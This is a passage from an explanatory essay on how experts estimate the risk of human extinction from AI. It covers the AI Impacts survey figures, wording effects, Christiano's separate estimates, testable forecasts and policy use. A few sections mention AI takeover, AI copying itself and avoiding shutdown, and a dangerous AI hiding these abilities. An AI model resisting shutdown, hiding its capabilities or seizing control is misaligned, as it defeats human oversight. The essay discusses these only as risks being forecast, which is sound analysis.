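A much larger survey comes from AI Impacts, a research group led by Katja Grace. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), it invited everyone it could contact who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 researchers took part in 2023. Each of them saw one of three questions, chosen at random, about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in the version they published in a journal, also give the share of people who answered 10% or more:

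| Cause and period in the question | Median | Mean | Answered 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no time limit | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI, no time limit | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |

The answers are consistent in that the mean probability was no higher with the time limit than without it, but it was only slightly lower. Because different people answered each version, a difference this small could be due to chance.

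If we take the means literally, nearly nine-tenths of the risk falls in the first hundred years, and if humanity survived them, the risk for the rest of time would be only about 2%. That would fit the view that the danger lies in the transition to advanced AI. But the researchers may have thought "unlikely, but not very" and written 5% regardless of the period. Asking the same person for both figures would help distinguish these explanations.

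The answers in the third row break a similar rule. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause a disaster, so it can't be more probable than all of them together. Yet people who read the narrower question gave higher answers, and a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. Naming a cause may have made the disaster easier to imagine, which fits the blogger's warning about detailed stories in the last section.

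None of the three versions comes close to supporting near-certainty. The spread of answers to the first question implies that at least three-quarters of the researchers gave 24% or less. Because the question includes disempowerment, their probabilities for extinction alone may be lower. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace says it isn't clear how much of the total is literal extinction, and that some people mentioned other disasters in their written comments.

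### The effect of wording and audience

The same researchers also had to divide 100% among five long-run effects of human-level AI, from extremely good to extremely bad, with extinction as the example of "extremely bad". The mean for that outcome was 9%. This was lower than the other figures, even though the question told them to assume that human-level AI would exist, which should have raised their estimates. Having to leave room for good outcomes may have made the bad ones seem less likely.

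Wording had its most extreme effect in a 2023 study of American college graduates by Karger and colleagues. The graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI fell by nearly six orders of magnitude when the researchers first gave them examples of rare events, such as a one in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". Grace doubts that AI researchers' 5% estimate reflects a belief in a tiny probability, because someone who thought the chance was one in a million and felt obliged to give a whole percentage would write 0% or 1%. She also points out that people who have thought a lot about the subject, and have presumably seen other examples of rare events, give estimates similar to or slightly higher than those of people who haven't.

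Answers can depend as much on who is asked as on how the question is worded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard talk, which adapted the AI Impacts question without a time limit. Before the talk, the mean answer was 50.5% and the median fell between 40% and 60%. People who choose to attend such a talk are probably more worried than most, so this is poor evidence that opinion in general has shifted. The organizers also offered ranges instead of asking for a number, and added the word "unimpeded" in brackets, which may have led people to assume that nobody would step in. AI had also advanced a great deal in the two or more years between the surveys.

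*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that many AI experts have had little exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety. But better-informed researchers don't necessarily give higher estimates. In the AI Impacts survey, people who had barely thought about the social effects of very advanced AI gave the same median estimate, 5%, as everyone else.

Forecasts can also be misreported after people have answered. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular panel of AI experts, and in 2025 it asked them what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI progress had most resembled a "rapid" scenario. The average answer was 23%, which the institute at first reported as the probability of the scenario. A reader of *Introducing LEAP* (2025) pointed out that an expected share of votes isn't a probability. If everyone were sure that 23% of the panel would choose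 "rapid", they would also be sure that most of the panel would not. The institute corrected the wording.

### Christiano's separate events

In 2023 Paul Christiano, who argued with Soares about whether an AI would spare humanity, published a set of estimates that avoids much of this confusion. He gave separate probabilities for several events instead of one for "doom":

| Event | Period | Probability |
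|---|---|---|
| AI takes over | No stated limit | 22% |
| Most humans die | Within 10 years of building powerful AI | 20% |
| Humanity irreversibly ruins its future | Within 10 years of building powerful AI | 46% |

He used "powerful AI" to mean AI that makes human labour obsolete. The 22% combines a 15% chance of takeover by systems that humans build and a 7% chance of takeover by later systems that those AIs build. Takeover accounts for 11 points of the 20%, and other causes account for the rest.

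Someone could quote any of Christiano's three numbers as his "probability of doom", but the largest mostly covers futures that go permanently wrong while most people remain alive.

Christiano's periods also begin when someone builds powerful AI, so two of his claims could in principle be tested within ten years of that event, whenever it happens. His 22% figure for takeover has no time limit. One reader pointed out that it is therefore wrong to divide 11% by 22% and conclude that a takeover has a 50% chance of killing most people, because some takeovers might kill them after the ten years. Christiano replied that he expected almost all takeovers to happen within the ten years anyway, and that his views weren't precise enough to separate the two. He told another reader that "most humans" meant more than half, not everyone.

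He also estimated the chance of a takeover by AI systems that humans build if nobody tried to prevent it. He put this at about 50%, rising to perhaps 80–90% if the lack of effort continued indefinitely and nothing else went wrong. The higher figure therefore depends on both removing the time limit and assuming that people never respond. He doubted that this assumption about people was fully coherent, and said readers should treat all his numbers as having "0.5 significant figures".

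### Claims that survival can't refute

Yampolskiy's forecast will have failed if people are still alive in a hundred years. Yudkowsky and Soares's claim has no end date, so human survival to any particular year can't disprove it. It applies only once someone builds a superintelligence, and even then its defenders could always say that extinction was still to come.

A prediction of extinction can be meaningful and true without giving a date. "Everyone alive today will die" gives no date either, and we have excellent evidence for it. But the evidence for an undated prediction of extinction has to come from something other than waiting to see whether people survive.

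Survival can still count against the claim if its defenders say how the risk is spread over time. If two people are both 99% sure that superintelligence will eventually kill everyone, one might put the chance of extinction in the first 20 years after someone builds it at 90%, and the other at only 10%. If people survive those 20 years, the first person's probability of eventual extinction should fall to 90%, but the second person's only to 98.9%. Someone who won't give dates can't say how much those 20 years should count.

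Rosenberg and colleagues asked their participants to find questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would bring the two sides closer. The best question was whether METR, an organization that tests AI for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory. The last two are on Bostrom's list of convergent goals, though such a finding would show only that AI can pursue them, not that it will. The concerned group's median probability of such a finding was 25%, and the sceptics' was 1%.

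Answering even this question would resolve little of the disagreement. If the answer were no, the median concerned participant would lower their estimate of existential catastrophe only from 25% to about 23%. The researchers expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents, 22.7 percentage points, by about 1.2 points. Participants also disagreed about what a yes would mean. Most would become more worried, but one concerned participant would have gone from 60% to 3%, reasoning that a dangerous AI clever enough to do these things would hide them, so an AI that did them openly was probably aligned.

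Other events would change only one group's estimates. If most people who had studied the alignment problem carefully agreed by 2030 that they had found a solution that should work, the concerned group's median estimate would fall from 25% to 2%, while the sceptics wouldn't change their estimates.

Anyone who thinks extinction is nearly certain could predict, for example, how often AI systems will resist shutdown in ordinary use by 2030, or how many serious incidents will occur despite safeguards. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a 2026 round of its expert panel with questions about smaller disasters involving AI and about whether a major government will restrict the release of a model. Such predictions would at least show whether a forecaster understands the steps that are supposed to lead to extinction.

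A good record of predicting AI progress is weaker evidence that a forecaster is right about extinction. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines predictions by a group in which three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. The group's median forecasts for tests of AI research skills were mostly accurate, which supports their judgement about AI's future capabilities but not about how it will behave.

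Many forecasters have underestimated AI progress. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected 2030. AI reached gold-medal standard in 2025. Experts in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would help solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven mathematical problems with a million-dollar reward. Alpöge and Claude proved one of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026.

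These errors matter for a forecast with a fixed end date, because dangerous AI that arrives earlier has more time to do harm before that date. In the panel's June 2026 round, described in Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the experts' median date for human-level AI was 2050. If that date is again too late by a decade or more, their estimates of the risk by 2050 could be much too low, while their estimates for the next thousand years would hardly need to change.

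### Should governments use these numbers?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from millions of past crashes, and astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path, but there is no such record or tested theory for superintelligence. Forecasters are left with personal judgement, and none of them can show that they are good at judging extinction risk, because there are no past cases to score them on.

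The forecasters' own evidence partly supports this argument. Rosenberg and colleagues note that most research on the accuracy of such judgements covers world politics over periods of up to two years. One study found that experts still beat simple extrapolation over 25 years on some types of question, but they were much less accurate than over short periods. Geoffrey Hinton, whose recent estimate is 10% to 20%, told CNN that anyone who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess", Axios reports.

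Grace replies in the AI Impacts FAQ that governments can't avoid guessing. A decision to rush or regulate a technology already depends on someone's view of the dangers, and the guesses of many well-informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever makes the decision. She adds that, even if its numbers are rough, the survey was useful because it disproved a common belief that nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction. But she thinks the numbers are a reason to study the risk urgently rather than to act on the exact figures.

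This answers the claim that the estimates are useless, but not the objection to treating them as measurements. If a minor change of wording can double the median, a government shouldn't spend twice as much on safety because a survey's median is 10% instead of 5%. It can still look for policies that make sense across the range of estimates. One of the sceptics in the study thought the response to a 1% chance that 60% of humanity will die should be the same as the response to a 25% chance, because both are far too high. That is reasonable for precautions such as testing dangerous systems before release. A permanent worldwide ban on advanced AI would mean giving up much more, so the case for one could depend on whether the risk is nearer 1% or 99%.
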